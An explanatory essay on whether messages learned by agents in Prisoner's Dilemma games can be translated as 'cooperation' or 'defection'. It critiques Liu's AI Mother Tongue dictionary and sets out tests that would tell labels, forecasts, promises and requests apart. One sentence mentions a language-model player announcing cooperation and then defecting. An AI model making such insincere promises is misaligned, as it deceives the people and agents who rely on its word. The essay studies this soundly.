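# Translating learned messages as "cooperation" and "defection" in Prisoner's Dilemma games, and testing the translations

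## Learned messages, the Prisoner's Dilemma and what a dictionary claims

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop through training, using symbols that have no meaning at the start. They learn to use the symbols by trial and error on a task where sharing information helps them. Researchers sometimes compile a dictionary that pairs the agents' messages with words of a human language. When the task is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which individual gain conflicts with mutual benefit, the words are usually "cooperation" and "defection".

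The philosopher David Lewis described the basic setting, signalling games, in 1969. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications in the field and found an upsurge between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. One long-run aim of the field is communication that both people and machines can follow. But Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, warn that without careful experimental design an emergent language may contain nothing like a word.

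### How a symbol comes to have a use

The smallest case has one sender, one receiver and two symbols. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and only the sender can see the weather. The sender sends X or Y. The receiver sees only the symbol, then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Both earn 1 if the act suits the weather and 0 otherwise.

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses urns to describe learning in a game of this form. The sender has one urn for rain and one for sun, and each starts with one ball marked X and one marked Y. The receiver has an urn for X and an urn for Y, each with one ball per act. In every round both players draw at random from the urn that applies and follow the ball. If the act suits the weather, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. Suppose it rains, the sender happens to draw X and the receiver happens to draw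 "umbrella". The sender's rain urn now holds two X balls and one Y, so the chance of drawing X the next time it rains has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of taking the umbrella on seeing X has risen by the same amount, and each further success of this kind raises both chances again. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* reports a proof that in this simplest game the process ends in a working code with probability 1.

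The agents could learn to use X for rain and Y for sun, or the reverse, and either code works perfectly. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) computes the payoffs for a game with the same structure. A receiver who has to guess earns 0.5 on average, and either code raises that to 1. Since nothing favours one code over the other, separate training runs will generally produce incompatible languages. The entry "X: rain" may therefore be true of one pair of agents and backwards for another pair with the same design and training.

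In a third stable arrangement, which game theorists call babbling, the sender emits symbols at random, the receiver ignores them, and neither can gain by changing alone. The urn learners escape babbling in the two-state game, but other learners in other games may not, so the fact that agents send symbols is no evidence that the symbols carry information.

Neural agents use adjustable numerical weights instead of urns, and their messages may be long sequences of symbols, but the principle is the same. In much of the research, the experimenter also knows what there is to talk about, because the sender has to describe a picture or an object. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that the designers of one early image experiment set it up to encourage the agents to tie their symbols to known categories of image. The plain Prisoner's Dilemma has no picture or object to describe, so a message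 can only be about the players' own choices, past or future. This makes the game a hard place to start translating.

### The game and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who makes the same offer to two accomplices in separate cells. Each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperate", or C, and confessing "defect", or D. These are labels for two choices in a payoff table, so a player who stays silent has chosen C whether the reason was loyalty, calculation or a coin toss.

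Four payoffs define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two cooperators. P, the punishment, goes to each of two defectors, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates against a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common choice of numbers is 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first:

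| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for C and 5 for D. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for C and 1 for D. Row does better with D in both cases, which means that D dominates C. The same holds for Column, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

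Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can now answer a defection later. It also calls for a distinction between a move, which is the choice of C or D in one round, and a strategy, which is a rule that says what move to make after every possible history of play. Repetition alone does not rescue cooperation in theory. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, the last round is an ordinary single game and both defect in it. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the argument runs back to the start. (People seldom play this way, except near the end.)

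The argument starts from a known last round, so it does not apply when there isn't one. Let γ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one or, equivalently, the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against this opponent is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is at least 1/2.

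Tit-for-tat, which is milder, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, even though all 63 entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. But its mildness makes it less effective at deterring defection. A player who alternates D and C against tit-for-tat gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²), which is more than steady cooperation earns when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, the alternating player gets about 7.81 and the steady cooperator 7.5.

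Garrido-Merchán concludes that whether learning agents can sustain cooperation in experiments depends on γ, and on whether they have any memory of past rounds, at least as much as on the learning method. Translating a message as "cooperation" is also ambiguous, because the word can describe a move or a strategy. A tit-for-tat player who has just suffered a defection will play D, even though most people would call its strategy cooperative.

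### Adding a channel

In each round, the agents can also send each other a message before they move. A message is a symbol or a sequence of symbols. Messages are usually cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and do not directly affect the payoffs, so an agent can send any message and then play either C or D.

In a single round between self-interested players, cheap talk doesn't change the argument for defection, because D gives a higher payoff than C whatever anyone has said. Each player also gains when the other plays C, so each has a reason to send whatever message would encourage that, and the receiver has a reason to discount it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an evolutionary version, due to Arthur Robson, that begins with a population of defectors. A few mutants appear who give a "secret handshake", cooperate with anyone who returns it, and defect against everyone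 else. They take over the population, but are then replaced by mutants who give the handshake and defect. A researcher who translated the handshake as "cooperation" would have been right when the first mutants had taken over and wrong after the second had replaced them, even though the signal was the same.

Joint reward, where the experimenter trains both agents on the sum of their payoffs, changes the incentives. The sums in the table are 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does, and 2 when neither does. If the other agent plays C, an agent on joint reward gets 6 for C and 5 for D; if the other plays D, it gets 5 for C and 2 for D. C is now the dominant move, as it is whenever 2R > T + S > 2P. The payoffs no longer pose a dilemma, and in the plain game the agents have nothing to negotiate, since C is best whatever the other agent says or does. Messages could still help if one agent saw something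 relevant that the other did not, as in the game with the umbrella. Otherwise, agents on joint reward can reach mutual cooperation without exchanging any information, so a high rate of C among them is weak evidence that their messages had any effect.

### What an entry asserts, and what it is for

A gloss is the human-language translation that a researcher assigns to a message or part of one, and a dictionary is a table of messages and their glosses. A researcher who writes "message 17: cooperation" claims that message 17 is related to the human concept of cooperation, but the table rarely specifies how. The message might announce the sender's next move, respond to the partner's last move, or serve as a request.

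Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, saw that the choice of relation can change the translation. At the time, researchers mostly grouped the situations in which agents sent similar messages, then tried to assign each group a meaning by hand. Andreas and his co-authors wanted an automatic method, so they had to define when two messages mean the same thing. One definition treats a message's meaning as what it reveals about the speaker's situation, expressed as the probability of each situation given the message and what the listener already sees. The other treats it as what the message makes the listener do, expressed as the probability of each action given the same two things.

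Andreas and colleagues give an example with two languages for three shapes. One has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker sees a large hexagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a true belief about the shape. But "few" is the only word in the poorer language that guarantees a pull on "large", so a translator who wants the listener to act correctly has to use it, even though the listener then believes something false. Andreas and colleagues chose the relation that preserves belief, which is the right choice for a dictionary meant to help people understand the agents. If a dictionary doesn't state its relation, readers can't tell whether its translations preserve belief or action.

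The same paper shows why such a table would be useful. In its example, two cars that cannot see each other approach a crossing and avoid a collision by exchanging learned messages. They may be sending exact coordinates at every moment, or only announcing when they enter and leave the crossing. Both schemes work, but an engineer would need to know which one the cars use to work out when they might fail. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists verification and collaboration between people and robots among the reasons for making learned protocols interpretable, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) treats their lack of interpretability as a drawback wherever people must be able to diagnose communication failures. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) argues for automated tools to interpret them. For the Prisoner's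 Dilemma, Liu's *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) offers a dictionary as a way to track symbols in real time and find when an agent changed its decision.

These uses also determine the harm a mistake can do. Suppose an operator watches a log and steps in whenever "defection" messages become frequent. If the dictionary comes from one training run and the agents from another that settled on the opposite code, the operator will step in when the agents cooperate and do nothing when they defect. A less obvious mistake is to read too much into the ordinary meaning of a word. Someone who sees "cooperation" beside a symbol may expect the agent to forgive a lapse, or to behave as well towards a new partner, when the researcher observed only that C tended to follow the symbol. Good scores will not reveal either mistake. Agents can coordinate without understanding one another, a possibility that *Successful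 Misunderstandings* examines, and they can certainly do so without an observer understanding them.

### Prediction and use

Translating a message as "cooperation" or "defection" raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the translation predicts the sender's move. Answering it requires comparing how often the sender plays C after the message with how often it plays C overall. If an agent cooperates in 95 per cent of all rounds, a message followed by C 95 per cent of the time does not help predict its move. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measures how much the message helps. The second question is whether the translation describes what the message does between the agents, which depends on how the receiver responds to it and why both agents keep using it.

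*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) draws a closely related distinction between informational and functional content. The informational content of a signal is how probable each state of the world is once the signal has occurred. In the umbrella example, suppose the sender emits X in rain and Y in sun, while the receiver leaves the umbrella at home on X and carries it on Y. Every round is a failure, yet X indicates rain as reliably as it would between two perfectly coordinated players. Functional content also requires that some process of selection or learning maintain the sender's and receiver's habits, and that the receiver respond to the signal differently from at least one other signal. The content is then the state of the world that makes this response beneficial. A vervet monkey's alarm call has the functional content "snake" even if most calls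 are false alarms, because the occasions when there is a snake maintain the habit. "Snake" is then a correct account of what the call is for, although it would score badly as a forecast.

Their definitions concern states of the world, so applying them to a player's own coming move is an extension, though seemingly a modest one. The gap it exposes also appears inside a single message. Freeborn discusses a game in which two senders describe a professor's outfit, one distinguishing a dress from a suit and the other red from blue, and a receiver must pick out one of four outfits. An analyst who studied only the senders would translate one of the symbols as "red" and be right every time it appeared. But the receiver in the standard model has learned a response to each pair of symbols as a whole. Without the symbol for dress or suit, the symbol for red no longer helps it at all, so nothing in the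 receiver's behaviour corresponds to the entry "red".

In Prisoner's Dilemma games, what a message predicts about the sender's move can also differ from its effect on the partner. One agent may send a symbol before every C while its partner ignores the channel, having learned its moves from the payoffs alone. Translating the symbol as "cooperation" then predicts the sender's move perfectly, even though the symbol communicates nothing to the partner. Another agent may send a symbol that reliably leads its partner to play C, then play D itself. An analyst who translated that symbol as "cooperation" would be wrong about the sender's move but would have identified a real effect on the partner.

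## A case examined: the AI Mother Tongue dictionary

In *AI Mother Tongue*, a single-author preprint, Liu trained two agents to exchange symbols in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then compiled a dictionary that translates their messages as "cooperation" or "defection". Liu dated the first version July 16, 2025, and the September 2 revision has the same decoding rule, payoffs and training losses.

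Liu set out to solve the problem of babbling. In 2019 Eccles and colleagues proposed extra training terms to get agents out of it. Some push the sender to send different messages in different situations, and others push the receiver to act differently on different messages. These terms are inductive biases, features of a learner's design that favour some solutions over others before the learner has any experience. Liu suspected that they were over-engineering, and that agents with a ready-made stock of symbols would learn to communicate without them.

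### Pictures, symbols and replies

The symbols come from a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, a neural network that compresses data into code numbers. Liu used one on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. An encoder turns each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network also stores K vectors in a table called the codebook, and a quantizer finds the stored vector closest to the image's. That vector's position in the codebook is the symbol. A decoder redraws the digit from the stored vector alone. Before the game begins, training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder until the redrawn digits resemble the originals.

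Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the codebook held (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), numbered 0, 1 and 2. An image that the encoder places at (0.9, 0.2) is closest to (1, 0), so its symbol is 1. The order of the rows doesn't affect which vector is closest. If two rows were swapped, the images closest to them would get different numbers.

In each round, Agent A receives the encoded image and its label, and picks a sequence of symbols, such as [10, 15]. Agent B receives that sequence and replies with its own. Both agents use the same codebook, which Liu says forces them to share a vocabulary. Symbol 10 therefore refers to the same stored vector for both, but this doesn't determine what either agent will do with it.

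In some of Liu's formulas, the message is the same as the image's code. In training, however, A samples its message from a policy network, which gives a probability to every available symbol. The codebook supplies the symbols, and A learns separately which ones to send, so a symbol that helps the decoder draw a 7 may appear in messages about any digit.

B also has little to learn from A about the picture. One passage describes B as seeing only A's sequence, but the equations also give B the encoded image and the label. If the equations are right, B can learn something new from A's message only about A's own behaviour.

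### Training and its reported course

After both agents have picked their sequences, a program converts each sequence into C or D, looks up the two payoffs and adds them. Both agents learn from this joint reward through REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The larger the reward, the more REINFORCE raises the probability of the sequence just sampled. The urns in the umbrella game work similarly, with a reward of 10 adding more balls than a reward of 3, and a reward of 0 adding none. Because the joint reward is never negative here, a sequence becomes rare only because others gain more.

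Liu also added several auxiliary losses, which are extra quantities that training tries to reduce. One trains a network to predict the joint reward from a sequence. Another trains each agent to predict its partner's reward or, according to a different passage in the paper, its partner's sequence. An entropy term keeps the agents trying varied sequences for longer. An "intent" loss trains networks on both sides to predict from A's sequence whether A is cooperating or defecting.

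Liu used the dictionary to describe what the agents did over 10,000 rounds. For about the first 100 rounds, they tried some sequences that the dictionary lists as "defection". These earned less, and the agents soon used them much less often. Between rounds 100 and 200, they used many different "cooperation" sequences. After that, they settled on one "cooperation" sequence and sent it in most rounds, and the joint reward levelled off at about the same time. Liu calls the narrowing "spontaneous semantic compression" and interprets the middle phase as a search for the best communication strategy.

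The comparison conditions did much worse. Agents trained with the biases that Eccles and colleagues proposed had not settled after more than 10,000 rounds, and their joint reward sometimes fell to zero. Agents trained with neither those biases nor the full AI Mother Tongue set-up settled after about 9,000. The difference between 200 rounds and 9,000 is large, but Liu doesn't report how many times each condition was run. This matters because REINFORCE's updates are noisy, as Liu acknowledges, so one run can differ a good deal from the next.

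### The rule behind the dictionary

The agents output only sequences, so the program needs a rule for turning a sequence into a move. Liu supplied one that makes the move C if the first symbol is below K/2 and D otherwise. With a codebook of 64 entries, a first symbol from 0 to 31 produces C and one from 32 to 63 produces D. Later symbols have no effect on the sender's move, so [20, 33] is a cooperative move and [33, 20] is a defection.

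This makes the basic glosses true by stipulation. The agents could not have learned to use low first symbols for defection, because the program would have carried out C whenever they sent one. In the umbrella game, by contrast, the agents could settle on either code. One practical advantage of the stipulation is that an operator can use a dictionary from one training run to translate the moves in another without mistaking cooperation for defection, as long as K and the rule stay the same.

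Liu's analysis toolkit tests for a statistical correlation between the agents' codes and their choices to cooperate or defect, and Liu takes the correlation as confirmation that the codes "carry behavioral intentions". For an agent's own codes, the correlation follows from the rule. When A is equally likely to play C or D, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about its move, and seeing the first symbol removes all of it. This would be true even if both networks were untrained and produced random numbers.

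The rule also conflicts with Liu's category of "hybrid codes", which cover multiple patterns of behaviour. Under the rule, every sequence produces exactly one move by its sender, so a code can be hybrid only in some other respect, perhaps in how the partner responds. The toolkit also maps the codebook vectors, and Liu expects cooperative and defective codes to look distinct on that map. But the rule divides the symbols by row number, and the order of rows in a VQ-VAE codebook is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect symbols 0 to 31 to lie together.

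It is more useful to ask whether A's sequence correlates with B's move, because the rule doesn't determine the answer. But a correlation could still mislead, because both agents were learning to cooperate at the same time. Suppose that they ignore each other, and that each plays C in half of the first 100 rounds and all of the next 100. Over the 200 rounds, B will on average play C in 83 per cent of the rounds in which A does, and in only 50 per cent of the others. This gap arises only because both agents cooperate more in the later rounds. Liu gives no figures that would distinguish influence from this kind of shared trend.

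Since the first symbol fixes the move, A's message is also not cheap talk. Sending it commits A to a move and so affects A's payoff. B receives the sequence before replying and can in effect see A's move, which makes the game closer to a sequential one. "Cooperation" is an accurate translation of the first symbol when it fixes a cooperative move, but it describes a move A has already made rather than a promise or a proposal.

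### A dilemma only on paper

The payoffs alternate between two tables. In every round, a lone defector gets 5 and two defectors get 0 each. Two cooperators get 4 each in odd rounds and 5 each in even ones, and a lone cooperator loses 2 in odd rounds and 1 in even ones.

| | Odd rounds | Even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T, defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 5 |
| R, mutual cooperation | 4 | 5 |
| P, mutual defection | 0 | 0 |
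| S, cooperating against a defector | −2 | −1 |
| Joint reward, both cooperate | 8 | 10 |
| Joint reward, one cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Joint reward, both defect | 0 | 0 |

If each player maximizes their own payoff, the odd rounds are a true Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish B who saw A cooperate would defect to get 5 instead of 4, and a selfish A who foresaw this would defect too. In even rounds R equals T, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, although defection is still the safer choice against a defector.

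Liu's agents, however, learned from the joint reward. This makes C the dominant move in both kinds of round (last three rows of the table), as it does with the textbook payoffs. Liu acknowledges that mutual cooperation gives the highest total in every round, and says the odd–even variation was meant to change the rewards without changing the best decision.

These numbers are enough to explain the early decline of "defection". While B still plays C and D equally often, a C sequence from A earns an average joint reward of 5.5 in odd rounds and 7 in even ones, compared with 1.5 and 2 for a D sequence. REINFORCE therefore favours low first symbols from the start, even if B ignores them. Liu reports no control without a channel, so the rise in joint reward does not show that messages contributed to it. For the same reason, the poor results of the comparison agents are weak evidence about communication.

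Liu describes the convergence as "Nash equilibrium-driven". In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. With individual payoffs, mutual cooperation in an odd round is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under the joint reward, but only because the experimenter changed what each agent maximizes.

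The paper's prose and equations are inconsistent in places. In the prose, mutual cooperation yields a total of 3 + 3 = 6, matching the common textbook payoffs, but in the equation it yields 8 or 10. The prose also bases the bonus on whether the image's label is even or odd, while the equation uses the round number. If the experiment followed the equation, the images did not affect the payoffs. Cooperation is the best choice for the pair under either version of the odd–even rule. The code would show which version the agents trained on. Liu promised to share the code after publication, along with an AI tool for checking training data. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public repository for the experiment and no independent replication.

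### The intent loss and the claim of no bias

The intent loss is hard to reconcile with Liu's statement that the experiments used no artificial inductive biases. It trains networks to recover the analyst's two categories, C and D, from A's sequence. The correct category depends only on the sequence's first symbol, so a network that does well on this task has learned the decoding rule.

It is unclear how much the loss affected the messages themselves. It may have improved only the networks that make the predictions, without changing how A chooses a sequence. Liu, however, credits the intent and prediction losses in particular with teaching agents to interpret a given sequence consistently as "cooperation". If so, an auxiliary loss helped produce what the paper attributes to spontaneous emergence. Otherwise, the loss does not undermine the paper's claim, but the consistency needs another explanation,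 most obviously the shared decoding rule.

The results still support the narrower claim that agents with a shared codebook reached a high joint reward without the two biases that Eccles and colleagues had proposed. That could be useful to an engineer who wants fast training, regardless of how much the messages contributed.

### Feigning and waiting

Liu also suggests that the dictionary's two words cover finer meanings. A human reader might take both [10, 15] and [20, 33] to mean "cooperate", but [10, 15] could mean "feigning defection to ultimately cooperate" and [20, 33] could mean waiting to see before deciding to cooperate. These are claims about strategies rather than moves. Liu makes them tentatively and reports no test of them.

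They fit the game's design badly. To feign defection, A would have to make B expect D and then play C. But A's sequence settles its move at once, and any B that has learned the decoding rule will see C in the first symbol. A can't reveal later in the round that it was cooperating. It also can't wait to see what B does, because A goes first.

A cannot wait from one round to the next for B to show good behaviour, because its policy network receives only the encoded image and its label, with no record of earlier rounds. Training changes A's habits over time, but a trained A cannot base its choice on what B did last. This also rules out tit-for-tat, so Axelrod's work on reciprocity, which Liu cites in support, does little to explain these agents. "Wait and see" would describe B better, since B sees A's sequence before it replies.

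A simpler hypothesis is that [10, 15] and [20, 33] are synonyms. For both to produce C, K must be greater than 40. If K is 64, there are 4,096 possible two-symbol sequences, and 2,048 of them produce C. During rounds 100 to 200, the agents had learned that low first symbols led to higher payoffs, but neither the decoding rule nor the payoffs favored one such sequence over another. One would therefore expect a variety of "cooperation" sequences even if the agents were not searching for strategies.

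The later dominance of a single sequence could be due to chance. Each time a sequence earns 8 or 10, REINFORCE makes it more likely, so one that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead. Liu suggests instead that the winner was probably the simplest and most direct cooperative strategy, the one requiring least "cognitive overhead". But the same network produces two sequences of the same length by the same computation, so it's not obvious why one would require less overhead. Repeating the training would help to test the two explanations. New runs with the same codebook should end on different sequences if chance picks the winner, and on the same few if simplicity does.

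The synonym hypothesis could still be wrong. B's network receives the whole sequence, so the second symbol might change B's reply even though it can't change A's move. An experimenter could test this by altering only that symbol. Joint reward gives B no lasting incentive to vary its reply, because C is its best reply in any case, but the reply could still depend on the symbol, especially early in training.

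By the end, there was little left to translate. If A sends the same sequence in nearly every round, whatever digit appears, B learns almost nothing by reading it. Liu regards this as efficient and compares it to an instinctive reaction. Yet Liu's table of training standards links near-uniform use of the codes to an expressive language and lists low entropy as a possible sign of collapse. The loss of variety did no harm in the agents' task, but the result is an unconvincing example of escape from babbling, because a constant message is as uninformative as a random one.

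Liu describes the dictionary more modestly when discussing how to extend the method to the strategy game StarCraft II. Liu notes that the current sequences map only to simple "cooperation/defection", and that messages about strategy would require a larger system. This description is hard to reconcile with the glosses about feigning and waiting, and it fits the experiment better. The dictionary does provide an exact record of the moves and the sequences that accompanied them. Liu could use it to date the decline of defection and to see that one sequence replaced many, which a log of C and D alone would not have shown.

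### The follow-up papers

Two later papers apply the AI Mother Tongue method outside games. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech and passes each text through a codebook of 256 symbols. One of its training terms, the symbol purity loss, penalizes symbols that appear with more than one human label. Suppose a symbol occurs ten times in a batch, eight times with sports stories and twice with business stories. Its average penalty is about 0.50, and it would be zero if all ten were sports stories. Liu also selected stories for the second phase of training partly by whether the symbol's most common label matched the story's true label.

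A dictionary of these symbols should match the human categories fairly well if the training succeeds, because that match was one of the training's goals. Presenting the match as a discovery about how the network divides up the news would therefore be a mistake. The paper has unfilled placeholders where the average purity scores belong, so it gives no measurement of how well the training succeeded. Classification accuracy was 50.94 per cent after the first phase and 47.32 per cent after the second.

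In the same paper, Liu sensibly warns that an analyst should not take a symbol's usual tendency as its meaning in a particular case. Symbol 227 appeared 598 times, and its most common label was Sports, at 34.95 per cent, yet the model assigned a headline about the Iraq war to World after producing 227 in both of its layers. Liu recommends looking at the whole chain, here 227 followed by 227. But that chain accounts for 596 of the 598 appearances, so it adds almost no information to the single symbol. The model answered correctly 49.33 per cent of the time after producing the chain, which is about its overall rate. A headline about basketball produces the same chain with almost identical confidence scores, and the model answers Sports. So neither the symbol nor the chain can have "World" or "Sports" as a fixed translation.

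*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, March 2026) attached a codebook of eight symbols to V-JEPA 2, a video model whose internal settings stayed frozen, to test whether the symbols would differ between kinds of action, such as archery and bowling. Symbol 5 was by far the most common in all five categories. Almost every archery clip received it, as did about 90 per cent of bowling clips, and the other bowling clips received symbol 4. Marching was the most varied, with roughly 70 per cent of clips receiving symbol 5, 20 per cent symbol 4 and 10 per cent symbol 3. For each pair of categories, knowing a clip's symbol removed between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of uncertainty about which category it belonged to.

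Liu reports that these differences are statistically significant, but adds that the tests treated patches of the same video as independent observations. The effective sample size is closer to the nine or ten videos in each category, so the 10 per cent of bowling clips with symbol 4 may be a single video. A dictionary that gave the most common symbol for each action would list the same symbol five times.

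This paper is much more careful than the first about what such results can establish. Liu points out that a perfect score for symbol stability was mathematically guaranteed, because the test passed the same videos through a system with no randomness. He counts the score only as a check that the system worked. The correlation between codes and moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma should be treated the same way. Liu also concedes that vector quantization has its own inductive biases, such as the size of the codebook and a tendency to force data into clusters. He says the results point to structure in the video model "but not necessarily causal semantics".

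Liu proposes a criterion called causal fidelity for future translations of symbols into ordinary language. When an experimenter changes something in the world, the description should change in the expected direction. Liu has not applied this criterion to "feigning defection" or "wait and see".

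## What "cooperation" could mean as a translation

Testing a translation for causal fidelity, the criterion Liu proposed for future translations, requires knowing which change in the world should change the message. The gloss "cooperation" is too ambiguous for this, because it could refer to the sender's move, the receiver's move, something that happened in the last round, or the kind of player the sender is. An experimenter would have to change something different in each case.

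Suppose agent A plays tit-for-tat against partner B. A sends symbol 7 whenever B has just cooperated and symbol 4 whenever B has just defected. Since tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, A then cooperates after every 7 and defects after every 4. From the second round on, an analyst will see that every 7 comes after B cooperates and before A cooperates, and may reasonably translate 7 as "cooperation". But the analyst cannot tell from the log whether this means B's last move or A's next one, because the two are always the same.

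### Seven readings

Symbol 7 might be a label for A's current move. A label is part of the move or fixes it, so A can't send 7 and then play D. The first symbol of each sequence in Liu's experiment was a label in this sense. The rules of the game provide the best evidence for this reading, because a log in which D never follows 7 looks the same whether A couldn't play D or just never chose it.

If A is free to play D after sending 7 but seldom does, 7 is a forecast, and it must predict A's move better than A's general record does. Even messages in plain English can fail that test. In one set of games in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative move followed 94.6 per cent of the messages that proposed cooperation and about 94.2 per cent of other messages. Nearly everyone was cooperating, so the proposals were of almost no use as forecasts,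 though they may still have been good proposals.

A promise is a forecast that the sender fulfils partly because it made the forecast. To test whether a message is a promise, an analyst would compare A's moves in the same situation with and without the message. The tit-for-tat player would copy B's last move even with the channel closed, so its message 7 doesn't commit it to anything. If 7 is a promise between them, B should also react worse to a D that follows 7 than to a D that follows 4. Promises can be insincere; for example, a language-model player can announce C in English and then play D.

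A request concerns B's move. Evidence for this translation would be that B plays C more often after receiving 7 than it would in the same situation without the message, and that A keeps sending 7 because of this effect. A's own move isn't evidence either way, because a player can ask for cooperation and then defect. The timing in the example is odd for a request, because A would gain most by asking just after B has defected, and that is when it sends 4, so "please carry on" would fit 7 better than "please cooperate".

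As a report, 7 would mean "you cooperated last time". Whether A sends it should then depend on B's last move, even in rounds where A's next move is different from usual. B normally knows what it did, so a report seems useful only if B has no memory or if A sometimes misperceives B's moves. In the second case, 7 would confirm that A saw B cooperate, and a 4 after B cooperated would warn B that A is about to retaliate by mistake.

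A symbol could also name a conditional strategy, as in "I play tit-for-tat". Tit-for-tat players would send that name before both C and D, and players who always cooperate would not send it, even in rounds when both kinds of player choose C. The symbol 7 cannot be such a name, because A also plays tit-for-tat in the rounds when it sends 4. An observer could still infer A's strategy from the whole pattern of 7s and 4s.

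Finally, 7 could be a badge, a mark by which like players recognize each other, and it need not describe anything. In the simplest set-up in *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals*, a player distinguishes only between partners who send the same message as it does and partners who send any other. An experimenter could test whether 7 is a badge by having a player with a quite different strategy send it. Players who use 7 as a badge should cooperate with that player, at least at first.

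Rounds where A departs from tit-for-tat, through an error or a change of habit, would help distinguish the readings. The table shows when we would expect A to send 7.

| Reading of symbol 7 | B has just cooperated, A is about to play D | B has just defected, A is about to play C |
|---|---|---|
| Label for A's move | Never | Always |
| Forecast of A's move | Rarely | Usually |
| Promise | Only if A breaks it | Possibly |
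| Request | Likely | Likely |
| Report of B's last move | Always | Never |
| Name of A's strategy | Always | Always |
| Badge | Always | Always |

The opening round is also useful because a tit-for-tat player begins with C, before B has done anything for A to report. If A sends 7 in that round, that is evidence against reading 7 as a report.

### Assertions and directives

Part of this difficulty is much older than neural agents. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis noticed that a signal in his games can often be read equally well as a statement or an instruction. In the umbrella game, if the sender emits X when it rains and the receiver takes the umbrella on X, then X could mean "it is raining" or "take the umbrella". In Lewis's terms, as set out in Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007), a signal-that is indicative, like an assertion, and a signal-to is imperative,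 like a directive. A signal that fits both descriptions is neutral. Lewis's test was who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the sender just passes on what it sees and the receiver must work out what to do, and imperative if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver simply acts.

Huttegger applies the test to animals. Vervet monkeys that hear the snake alarm stand up, look around and then decide what to do, so the call resembles an assertion. When they hear the leopard alarm, they usually run up a tree at once, so that call is more like a directive. California ground squirrels seem to choose their calls by how urgently the listeners must act. They usually give one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "ground" call for a hawk that is still far away and the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close. Translating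 the calls as "hawk" and "ground predator" would be right most of the time, because hawks usually arrive fast, but it would miss what the calls are for.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities. On this measure, a signal carries information about both the state the sender observed and the act the receiver will take. Once the umbrella players have settled on a code, X removes one bit of uncertainty about the weather and one bit about the umbrella, so the measure doesn't favor either as the translation. Huttegger concludes that such signals refer to pairs of states and acts, whereas an English sentence generally either describes a state or directs an act. The philosopher William Harms called the signals' double role primitive content and held that a signal can have it without being translatable into a human language. Franke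 (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, also describes the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games as apparent hybrids of assertion and directive.

Signals fit English words less well when agents have too few symbols. Skyrms simulated learners with three states, three acts and only two signals, so they could succeed at most two thirds of the time. They always settled on codes in which one signal stood for one state and the other covered the remaining two. English has no ordinary word for the second signal, whose nearest gloss is "one of the other two". Agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with two symbols and several things worth communicating have the same problem.

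Later models add structure to distinguish assertions from directives. Huttegger's model makes deliberation part of each player's strategy, so that in some states the sender should deliberate and in others the receiver should. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews the objections to this model. Franke objected that linguists do not classify sentences by whether the speaker deliberated. Kevin Zollman objected that the messages still carry complete information about both the state and the act, whereas an assertion should specify only the state and a directive only the act.

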